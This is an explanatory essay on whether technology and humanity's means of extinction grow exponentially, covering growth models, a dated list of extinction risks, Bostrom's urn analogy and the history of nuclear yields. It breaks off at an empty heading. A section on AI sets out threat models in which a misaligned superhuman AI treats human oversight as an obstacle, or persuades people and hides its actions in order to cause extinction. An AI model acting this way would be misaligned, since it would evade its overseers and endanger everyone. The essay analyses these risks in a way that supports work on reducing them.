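# Does technology advance exponentially, and do the means of human extinction grow with it?

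## The claim, and the kinds of growth it could mean

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so a quantity takes the same time to double whether it is small or large. Many writers hold that technology grows this way, because people use existing tools and knowledge to make new ones, and that it will continue to do so. Some add that humanity's means of destroying itself grow along the same curve. The idea is older than the atomic bomb and now appears throughout the literature on existential risk, which concerns events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Torres (2016), for example, argues in *Agential Risks* that many technologies with both good and harmful uses are becoming exponentially more powerful, and that some are also becoming easier to obtain, so the number of people able to harm society is growing.

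### The argument in four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Technology helps to make more technology (feedback).
2. As a result, technological capability grows exponentially (growth).
3. The means of human extinction grow with capability (danger).
4. The curve that fits the past extends into the future (extrapolation).

If all four premises hold, the means of extinction will keep doubling on a fixed schedule. But any one of them can be false while the others are true, as long as we read the growth premise as a claim about the curve and not about its cause.

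Suppose existing tools do nothing to speed up invention, and each inventor produces the same amount of new technology every year. If the number of inventors rises by 3 per cent a year, capability will still settle into exponential growth. When existing tools do speed up invention, the feedback can be too weak to produce exponential growth. If each generation of machine tools helps in building the next, but each is also a harder problem than the last, capability may keep rising while its percentage growth rate falls.

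The danger premise depends on what there is to invent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on this analogy, considers among other cases an urn with no black balls. In that case, the good average effect of past technology on human welfare is a fair guide to the future, and new technology will not bring ruin however fast people invent it. The urn might also hold only a few black balls that people happen to draw early, so that later inventions would add to human power without adding new means of extinction.

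The last premise, extrapolation, can fail even if the other three correctly describe the past two centuries, because growth may have a ceiling that past data do not show.

### Origins of the idea

The American historian Henry Adams, in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, measured progress by the world's coal output. He roughly estimated that the power people drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure once per decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams found accurate enough. He admitted that he had no such figures for earlier centuries, and he assumed a doubling every 25 or 50 years between 1400 and 1800.

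Adams also stated the danger premise, four decades before Hiroshima. Officials in his day had reason to fear assassins, and he expected that bombs "would double in force and number every ten years" if the rates of progress held. But he did not commit himself to one law of growth. He also offered a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. This grows faster than any exponential. He also allowed that the human mind might, like a vegetable, reach its limits of growth. He had figures for only one of these three laws, covering some sixty or seventy years.

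The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a specific mechanism for the feedback. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect at all, he thought, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He considered it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He also believed that human survival depended on building one early, so he saw growing capability as a protection against extinction, whereas Adams had seen a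 growing supply of bombs.

Good establishes that there is a loop, but not how strong it is. If each machine improves on its predecessor by only half as much as that predecessor improved on the one before, the gains add up to a finite sum and intelligence levels off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, therefore treats the intelligence explosion as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

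*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, he argues, each stage produces more capable methods and the next stage builds on them, so the "rate of progress of an evolutionary process increases exponentially over time". People also invest more in a method as it becomes more cost-effective, and from this he infers a second level of growth, in which the exponential rate itself grows exponentially. He concedes that progress from any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but he argues that a new method then takes over and the overall curve continues.

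In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling every ten years gives about 14,800 years, and he expected the doubling time to shrink, so his figure is roughly consistent with his assumptions. The weak point is the unit, because nobody can measure "years of progress" directly. For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies on a list of landmarks (fire, the wheel, the World Wide Web) that he picked himself. He has measurements only for particular technologies, above all computing.

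### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let A stand for the level of technology, A₀ for its level at the start, and t for time. Exponential growth follows the equation

dA/dt = rA, with the solution A(t) = A₀e^(rt).

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate r doubles every 0.69/r years, or every 6.9 years at 10 per cent a year (r = 0.10).

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the quantity itself. The simplest case is

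dA/dt = cA², with the solution A(t) = A₀ / (1 − cA₀t).

The percentage growth rate is now cA, so each doubling takes less time than the last. At time t = 1/(cA₀) the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Kurzweil uses the word differently, for a coming period of extremely rapid change in which he says growth rates will remain finite.

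Logistic growth, also known as an S-curve, has a ceiling K:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K), with the solution A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−rt)).

While A is much smaller than K, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and A grows almost exponentially. The yearly gain peaks when A reaches half of K, then shrinks as A levels off just below K.

All three curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at about 10 per cent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

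| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.7 |
| 20 | 7.4 | – | 6.9 |
| 40 | 54.6 | – | 35.5 |
| 60 | 403 | – | 80.3 |
| 80 | 2,981 | – | 96.8 |

The hyperbola is only about a fifth higher than the exponential at year 5, but at year 10 it has no finite value. No physical quantity can become infinite, so growth that fits a hyperbola must stop following it before the date at which the curve becomes infinite. The exponential and the logistic curve differ by 6 per cent after twenty years and by a factor of about thirty after eighty, so it is seldom possible to tell them apart from early data.

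### Why feedback alone does not give an exponential

A self-reinforcing cycle is a loop in which the output of a process raises the rate at which more of it appears. A single equation covers the whole range of such loops:

dA/dt = cA^φ.

The feedback exponent, φ, measures how strongly existing technology speeds the making of new technology. If φ is 0, existing technology makes no difference. If φ is ½, doubling the level of technology raises the yearly output of new technology by about 41 per cent. If φ is 1, it doubles the output, and if φ is 2, it quadruples the output.

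To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate. For every value of φ except 1, this gives

A(t) = [A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)ct]^(1/(1−φ)).

When φ is below 1, the quantity in the square brackets grows linearly, and A grows as a power of time. A grows linearly when φ is 0, roughly as the square of time when φ is ½, and roughly as the tenth power when φ is 0.9. Even a tenth power eventually falls behind any exponential, because its percentage growth rate keeps declining. When φ is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at rate c. When φ is above 1, the quantity in the brackets shrinks until it reaches zero at the finite time t = A₀^(1−φ) / ((φ−1)c), when A becomes infinite. The hyperbola in the table is the case φ = 2.

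Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. That is 1.41 times as long when φ is ½, equally long when φ is 1, and half as long when φ is 2. The hyperbola in the table takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 years the second and 1.25 the third, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 10 years.

Growth is therefore exponential only if φ is exactly 1, and small departures from 1 matter a great deal over long periods. If technology starts at 1 and c is 0.1, then after fifty years it reaches 58 with a φ of 0.9, 148 with a φ of 1, and 1,024 with a φ of 1.1. After a hundred years, the first figure is 1,024, the second is about 22,000, and the third is infinite. Technology strongly reinforces its own growth in all three cases, so inferring exponential growth from that feedback, as the growth premise does, would require showing that φ is 1 or very near it.

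Kurzweil obtains exponential growth by assuming φ = 1 in the equation above. In the mathematical model accompanying his essay, the power of computers is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building them, and the yearly addition to that knowledge is proportional to the power of computers. Together, these assumptions make knowledge grow in proportion to its existing stock. He calls the first assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But if computing power were proportional to knowledge raised to an exponent greater than 1, his equation would reach infinity at a finite date, contradicting his own statement that growth stays finite. Growth would no longer be exponential if the exponent were less than 1.

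To get his "double exponential", Kurzweil also multiplies computing power by the money people spend on computing, which he assumes grows exponentially. The correct solution of the resulting equation is an exponential whose rate grows exponentially, but the formula he prints has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which equals b^(cdt²). Under that formula the growth rate rises by a constant amount each year, a much slower acceleration. The curve he fits to historical computing data is a true double exponential, so the error is confined to the derivation. In either version, the extra acceleration comes from the growth of spending, which he assumes rather than derives from the feedback.

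The same holds for the number of people who do research. Let L be that number, let it grow at n per cent a year, and write dA/dt = cLA^φ with φ below 1. The percentage growth rate of technology is then cLA^(φ−1), which stays constant only if L grows as fast as A^(1−φ). Technology therefore settles into exponential growth at n/(1−φ) per cent a year. If φ is ½ and the research workforce grows by 3 per cent a year, technology grows by 6 per cent a year. Exponential growth in the historical record may therefore come from weak feedback and a growing workforce, and it would slow to growth as a power of time once the workforce stopped growing. Adams noticed that the workforce was growing, though not what this implied for technology. He counted a few scores or hundreds of minds at work on new sources of force in 1838 and many thousands in 1905.

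### Four quantities behind one word

"Capability" and "the means of extinction" are loose terms, and writers on the subject often use them interchangeably for four different quantities: the power of a given technology, the number of technologies that could kill everyone, the number of actors able to use them, and the probability of extinction. A growth curve for one is not evidence about the other three without further argument.

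Power is the easiest of the four to measure, in units such as calculations per second or tons of explosive, but a large gain in power can have modest effects. A post on the Singularity from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of computing. Computing power grew by about 60 per cent a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement, without fundamentally changing human existence. People do not value computation for its own sake, and turning it into things they do value is slow.

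The number of dangerous technologies is counted separately from their power. An extinction option is a technology, existing or foreseen, whose use or failure could kill all humans. A bomb a thousand times as strong as its predecessor is still one option, and once a weapon can kill everyone, further power adds nothing to the count. Torres shows that the count alone is a poor measure of danger by comparing two imaginary worlds. World X has many species-killing technologies and a peaceable population that almost never resorts to violence. World Y has only one such technology but a warlike population, and it is clearly more likely to destroy itself.

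Access is the number of actors who can use an extinction option, and its effect on risk depends on whether the concern is deliberate use or accident. Torres imagines "doomsday buttons" within reach of every person on Earth and asks who would press one. Anyone who did so on purpose would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead, which excludes most states and political terrorists. Far more actors could cause a catastrophe by mistake, so wider access adds many potential sources of accident and relatively few potential attackers. With enough buttons, though, a few attackers would suffice.

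The probability of extinction depends on all of this and on safeguards. The usual measure is the hazard, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand actors each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing extinction. The hazard is then about 0.1 per cent a year. If every decade the number of actors doubles and better safeguards halve the risk each poses, access grows exponentially but the hazard stays the same. If safeguards do not improve, the hazard doubles along with access.

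Technology can create both threats and safeguards, and whether the safeguards keep up is an empirical question. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* counts nuclear weapons and engineered organisms among the greatest risks to humanity, but also expects coming breakthroughs to provide powerful solutions to other great problems. Kurzweil, who also warns of engineered pathogens and self-replicating nanorobots, takes "a small measure of comfort" from computer viruses, because defences improved as the viruses spread and grew more sophisticated, and the damage remained small compared with the benefits of computing. He acknowledges that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argues that people would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. That may be so, but people learned to defend computer networks from a long series of successful attacks, and they could not learn from an extinction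 in that way.

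## Counting the technologies that could end humanity

People who say that the means of extinction are multiplying usually mean that the number of extinction options is growing. One way to check this is to list the options, date each one and see whether the running total curves upward. The result depends heavily on what counts as one option.

### A dated list

The table lists ten human-made means of extinction. Each kills people in a different way, so a war with hydrogen bombs appears twice, once for radioactive fallout and once for nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. The year is when a scientist or engineer first treated the danger as real.

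| Option | Year | Who raised it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic explosion that ignites the atmosphere | 1942 | Manhattan Project physicists | Impossible |
| Cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon with extra, long-lasting fallout) | 1950 | Leo Szilard | Feasible, no known example |
| Fallout from a hydrogen-bomb war | 1955 | Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others | Weapons exist |
| Misaligned AI (a system with goals its makers did not intend) | 1965 | I. J. Good | Hypothetical |
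| Engineered pandemic | 1969 | Joshua Lederberg | Feasibility in dispute |
| Nuclear winter | 1983 | Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and colleagues | Weapons exist, severity in dispute |
| Particle collider that destroys the Earth | 1983 | Piet Hut and Martin Rees | Hypothetical, very unlikely |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | 1986 | Eric Drexler | Hypothetical |
| Mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules) | 2024 | A group of biologists | Hypothetical |
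| Mass release of potent greenhouse gases | 2025 | Researchers at RAND | Gases exist, but not in the necessary quantity |

Some of these years are judgement calls. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic test, in 1945, but physicists were already asking in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Russell and Einstein's entry is more secure, because their manifesto said outright that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race". Good's entry is less secure, because he made his optimism about ultraintelligent machines conditional on their being docile enough to control but did not predict extinction. The date for greenhouse gases comes from a study by RAND, an American research organisation, although Bostrom had runaway global warming on his list in 2002.

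Fiction and satire would give much earlier dates. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. They credit H. G. Wells with the first story of scientists using the powers of nature to cause unprecedented destruction, in 1914, and describe a 1923 novel in which engineered bacteria make the food supply collapse.

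### A straight line fits better than an exponential

The running total of the ten entries, in order of date, can be compared with a straight line and an exponential, each with two parameters fitted by least squares. The best straight line adds one option every ten years and accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the total. The best exponential doubles every 47 years and accounts for 81 per cent. The exponential fits worse mainly because no entry is dated between 1986 and 2024, when the curve climbs fastest.

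The count depends on how the technologies are grouped. The ten entries belong to six families: physics accidents, nuclear weapons, AI, engineered biology, nanotechnology and greenhouse gases. They can also be split into a longer list. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) mentions three ways a collider might destroy the Earth, three routes from AI to global catastrophe and several variants of engineered biological threat. Counting these separately, and dating them by the papers he cites, adds two entries in 1999, one in 2017 and three in 2023.

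The table gives the share of the variation that each curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| How to count | Entries | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 10 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Merged into six families | 6 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Colliders, AI and biology split | 16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| The same splits, nuclear entries merged | 14 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Atomic war, AI and engineered biology dated from 1914, 1863 and 1923 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

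The exponential fits better than the line only in the fourth row, which lumps the older nuclear dangers together and splits the newer ones, and even there the difference is too small to be meaningful. A running total can never fall, so almost any rising curve will fit it fairly well. The grouping affects the forecasts more than it affects the fit. With the ten entries as listed, the line reaches 13 options by 2050 and the exponential reaches 15. With the fourth row's grouping, the line reaches 15 and the exponential reaches 21.

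If only existing technology counts, the list is too short to test for exponential growth. Fallout and nuclear winter come from the same bombs, so they make one entry. The greenhouse gases could count as a second, although nobody produces them in the necessary quantity. A straight line and an exponential curve both pass exactly through any two such points. If the gases are excluded because nobody makes enough of them, only nuclear weapons remain, and the count has been one since the 1950s.

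Published lists are no more consistent. Bostrom named eleven ways a sudden disaster might end intelligent life. He counted nanotechnology twice, once for deliberate misuse and once for accidents. He also included natural disease, asteroids, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down, and a catch-all for unforeseen dangers. Without the duplicate and these four, six man-made dangers remain. In an assessment for the US government, RAND (2024) covered six threats, of which two, asteroids and supervolcanoes, are natural. The other four are AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics and severe changes to the climate. The drop from six to four over 22 years doesn't mean that there are fewer man-made dangers, because RAND was assessing global catastrophes, most of which would fall short of extinction, and grouped them for a different purpose.

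### The count may follow attention

A list of dangers can grow because people invent new ones or because more people look for them. Hydrogen bombs had existed for three decades by 1983, when researchers added nuclear winter to the list after doing calculations about smoke. Likewise, factories could already make the potent greenhouse gases before RAND's researchers asked how much it would take to make the Earth uninhabitable.

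The ignition of the atmosphere, by contrast, was never a real danger. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because he requires only that a disaster has some probability given what people know. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to go ahead with a test, but it means that the list can grow or shrink because of a new calculation, even when technology hasn't changed.

For most of history, nobody could have drawn up such a list. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) dates the idea that humanity might cease to exist forever to the last couple of centuries. Moynihan's doctoral thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction*, treats the idea as a discovery with its own history. *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) starts with the earliest Greek philosophers and divides the history into "existential moods", periods in which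 people held different views on whether and how humanity could end.

Beard and Torres give four reasons why the idea came so late:

- Most scientists rejected the possibility that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that some fossil bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons.
- People saw humans as separate from nature, at least until Darwin.
- Religious accounts of the end of the world dominated thinking about humanity's fate until the nineteenth century.
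- Scientists did not agree until after 1950 on anything that could kill everyone, apart from the eventual running-down of the universe under the second law of thermodynamics.

Only the fourth reason has much to do with technology. The other three concern what people could imagine, and they would have kept any list made in 1750 short, whatever weapons existed then.

The number of people looking for ways humanity could end has also risen. Isaac Asimov published the first book-length non-fiction survey of such catastrophes in 1979, and Beard and Torres date the research field to the early 2000s. A field with dozens of specialists will find more dangers than a few worried physicists, and will divide them more finely. Most of the subdivisions in the longer lists above come from papers published in 2017 or later.

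Fear of extinction also comes in cycles. The essay *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* links these panics to the conviction that humanity is irredeemably flawed and destined to destroy itself. A fearful generation may take more dangers seriously than a complacent one with the same technology.

None of this proves that the true number of options is growing slowly. Researchers may have overlooked some for decades, and the long gap after 1986 may reflect a lack of interest. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) compare scholars who study only the coming decades to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. A list of extinction options has the same defect because it covers only the areas people have studied.

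### Which options could kill everyone?

Listing a technology does not show that it could cause extinction. By ÓhÉigeartaigh's standard, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Few of the listed technologies are clearly capable of this.

Nuclear weapons probably do not count as a technology that could end humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one model in which a war between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion people, and one between Russia and the United States over five billion, mostly through famine. Another team predicts less soot and milder effects. Some three billion people would survive even under the worse estimate, and he judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

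Michael Vermeer of RAND reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, he reports that even an AI that controlled every nuclear warhead would probably fail. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. Burning the world's most fuel-rich areas would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

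The two assessments are closer on pandemics than they first appear. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural disease could cause extinction by itself. He reports wide disagreement about engineered diseases. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider extinction from one extremely unlikely but don't rule it out, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance at 1 in 30 for the coming century. Vermeer's team judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat but saw a serious obstacle, because communities would isolate themselves and something would still have to reach them. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

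Ordinary climate change does not meet the test in either account. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, who find the direct risk of extinction very low, though he adds that other researchers consider the worst cases dangerously unexplored. According to Vermeer, people could survive even accelerated warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. His team was more worried about industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no habitable place on Earth, but someone would have to produce that much without international monitors noticing.

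Collider accidents differ from the rest because one would kill almost everyone, yet there is little reason to expect one. Published estimates of the risk from one American collider ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Cosmic rays have collided at much higher energies throughout the Earth's history without harm, which is better evidence of safety than any of the estimates.

Mirror life is too new for a comparable body of work. In 2024, a group of biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, arguing that such organisms would probably escape predators and the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, so the argument is based on what biologists know about ordinary organisms.

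So the option that certainly exists probably could not kill everyone, and the options that might are hypothetical or would require an enormous secret effort. This weakens the danger premise more as a claim about the past than as one about the future. ÓhÉigeartaigh suspects that technologies nobody has yet developed pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. He also warns against judging each danger alone, since a world recovering from nuclear war, for example, might be unable to divert an asteroid. But he considers extinction a very high bar even for several catastrophes together.

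### AI as an option and as a multiplier

AI is the hardest entry to count. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe, and two of them involve other entries on the list. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI might advance fields such as biology faster than anyone can govern them. In both cases AI makes existing ways to die more likely without adding a new one, so counting the options would not show the added risk.

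He links the third route, loss of control, most directly to extinction. An AI with superhuman abilities and goals that differ from ours might treat human oversight as an obstacle, then reshape the Earth's environment for its own purposes and kill everyone through indifference. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator.

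Vermeer's team effectively treated AI as a multiplier, because they gave it only the three known threats to work with. They concluded that it would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without humans, since it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed

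Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. ÓhÉigeartaigh disagrees on this point. An AI that kills people through indifference has no objective of extinction, so it fails Vermeer's first condition but could still end humanity. His condition makes sense for weapons and pathogens, which would have to find the last survivors one community at a time, but much less sense for a change to the whole environment, which would reach them without a search. The study is good evidence that existing tools are poorly suited to causing extinction, but weak evidence about what a far more capable system might invent.

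It is therefore reasonable to give loss of control its own entry and treat the other two routes as increasing the probability of nuclear war, pandemics and so on. This adds one to the total, however much AI increases the danger.

### The urn needs only continued drawing

If a single technology can destroy civilisation, the shape of the growth curve matters much less. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and supposes that at least one ball is black, meaning that it is such a technology. More precisely, his hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from carrying out illegal acts, the world cannot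 reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Both are well short of extinction. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would qualify. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for extinction and other permanent ruin, but most of his argument concerns devastation, so evidence for black balls in his sense is not necessarily evidence for technologies that could end humanity.

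Bostrom's main example is about how easily people can get a weapon. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments would have had to ban glass or batteries, and many cities would have burned anyway. That world would have the same number of weapon types as ours, and the explosion would be just as powerful. Nobody could have known beforehand which physics was real, and he concludes that we were lucky.

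The argument does not require invention to speed up, although exponential growth would bring the danger sooner. Suppose that each major invention has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a black ball. The chance of avoiding one over n inventions is then 0.999ⁿ, which falls to a half after 693 inventions and keeps falling towards zero. At a steady ten major inventions a year, reaching 693 takes about 69 years. If the yearly number starts at ten and doubles every twenty years, it takes about 35.

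The argument does require that the risk per invention not shrink too fast, as it might if people tend to draw the black balls early. If the chance again starts at 1 in 1,000 but shrinks by a tenth of a per cent with every draw, the total risk is finite, and there is a 37 per cent chance that people never draw a black ball, however long they continue. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research goes on, we will eventually pull it out. That follows if the urn holds a limited number of balls, but a single black ball in an endless urn could remain undrawn forever.

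A black ball can also stop being one. Bostrom says that we cannot un-invent anything, but that a period of vulnerability can end when people develop an affordable protection. The world might also change its institutions in time, so his hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

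## Nuclear weapons: a destructive power that stopped growing

Nuclear weapons are the only listed means of extinction with eight decades of data, though a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The data cover the power of the largest bomb, the number of warheads and the number of nuclear-armed states. All three rose quickly after 1945, but none has kept growing at its early rate.

### The largest explosion

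The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in August 1945 had a yield of about 20 kilotons, the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT. On 30 October 1961, a Soviet aircraft dropped the Tsar Bomba over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Its yield was 50 megatons, 2,500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and nobody has set off a larger bomb since. The yields in the table come from *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history of giant bombs.

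| Year | Largest explosion to date | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 20 kilotons (Nagasaki) | – |
| 1952 | 10 megatons (first full hydrogen device) | 0.8 years |
| 1954 | 15 megatons (Castle Bravo test) | 3.4 years |
| 1961 | 50 megatons (Tsar Bomba) | 4.0 years |
| 2026 | 50 megatons | no growth |

Air & Space Magazine's *King of the Bombs* gives 58 megatons for the last test, an old American estimate, but Soviet scientists settled on 50.

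A 2,500-fold increase is 11.3 doublings, so the record yield doubled every 1.4 years on average over the sixteen years. But most of the growth came from a single invention, the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite fusion fuel. Once it existed, the record yield took about four years to double. Growth had slowed long before it stopped, and an exponential curve drawn through only the first and last points does not show this.

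Extrapolating the growth in yield from 1954 would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Yield had grown 750-fold in nine years, and at that rate it would have reached about 2,600 megatons by 1961. Expert opinion would not have corrected the forecast. In July 1954 Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors, told a US government advisory committee that his laboratory was working on two new designs, Gnomon and Sundial. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and trigger Sundial, which would yield 10,000. The laboratory worked on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but never did.

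### Extending the curve to 2026

If yield had kept doubling every 1.4 years after 1961, it would have doubled about 46 times by 2026, and the largest bomb would have grown from 50 megatons to 3.2 × 10^15 megatons. At 4.18 × 10^15 joules per megaton, that is 1.3 × 10^31 joules, roughly the energy the Sun gives off in ten hours.

The Earth's gravitational binding energy is the energy needed to pull all of the planet's matter apart against its own gravity. For a sphere of uniform density, it equals 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. For the Earth, this gives 2.2 × 10^32 joules, and the planet's dense core raises the true value to about 2.5 × 10^32. The extrapolated bomb of 2026 falls short of that by a factor of nineteen, or a little over four doublings. If the curve continued, a single bomb could scatter the whole planet into space by 2032.

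Such a bomb is impossible to build. In 1962 the Los Alamos laboratory estimated that a 100-megaton weapon would weigh 30,000 pounds, or 13.6 tonnes. At the same yield per tonne, the bomb of 2026 would weigh over 400 trillion tonnes, as much as a ball of rock 65 kilometres across. Even perfect fusion would reduce that weight only about tenfold, because nuclear fuel contains a fixed amount of energy per kilogram. This sets a physical limit on how powerful a bomb of a given weight can be, but the record stopped growing at a size far too small for that limit to be the reason.

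### Why nobody built a larger bomb

Engineers in both countries could have built more powerful bombs. The Tsar Bomba was designed to yield 100 megatons. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist in charge, halved its yield by replacing the uranium in its final stage with lead, because he was uneasy about the deaths that fallout would cause. In 1958 the US Air Force asked for a study of weapons of up to 1,000 megatons. Air Force staff concluded that using one might be "feasible but not desirable", because the lethal radioactivity might not stay inside the enemy's borders.

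The military case for such weapons was weak because the radius of a bomb's blast damage grows with the cube root of its yield, while its weight grows roughly in proportion to the yield. According to Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 15 kilometres and a 100-megaton bomb out to 33. The larger bomb devastates a little under five times the area but weighs about ten times as much, so ten of the smaller bombs would devastate about twice the area for the same weight. By the same rule, the 2,500-fold growth in yield between 1945 and 1961 increased the blast radius only about 14-fold. Fire damage grows faster with yield than blast damage, but military planners usually based their estimates on blast.

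Missile accuracy is a common explanation for the move to smaller warheads. The distance at which a blast reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb that lands closer to a buried or hardened target can destroy it with much less yield. Wellerstein (2021) explains to a reader of *The possibility of bigger bangs* that planners cared about this distance because it determined how far a bomb could miss and still destroy its target. If better guidance halves the typical miss, one-eighth of the yield is enough. If it cuts the miss to a tenth, a 10-kiloton warhead can replace a 10-megaton one. Wellerstein gives more weight to delivery, since small warheads fit into submarines and one missile can carry several, each with its own target.

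Yet some generals still wanted giant bombs. In 1957 the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, made a 60-megaton weapon his top priority, partly to break open bunkers inside mountains. The Soviet test revived the idea. In early 1962 a scientist at a weapons laboratory noted that the military would like a few such bombs "even though no known targets justify such weapons". A year later Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, issued a formal requirement for a bomb with the highest yield a B-52 bomber could carry.

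The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 then prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, where nobody could test a very large bomb. The fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about three miles, and the deepest mine in the world is two and a half miles deep. The Atomic Energy Commission advised the White House that very high yields were the one area in which underground tests would teach it little. President Kennedy chose the treaty, and McNamara told Congress that the United States had no great interest in giant bombs after all. American engineers kept oversized bomb casings ready for years in case the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing, but it never did, and interest in giant bombs had ended by the late 1970s.

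The treaty probably made little difference to how large bombs finally became. Los Alamos thought it could build a 100-megaton bomb, twice the yield of the Tsar Bomba, within three years. Further doublings would have needed aircraft or rockets that did not exist, and nobody could name a target that needed such bombs. Restraint kept the record at 50 megatons instead of perhaps 100 or 200, but lack of demand would have ended the growth soon afterwards. Wellerstein similarly thinks the two governments gave up giant bombs mainly because they were hard to use, and much less because the destruction shocked them.

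### Warheads and the states that own them

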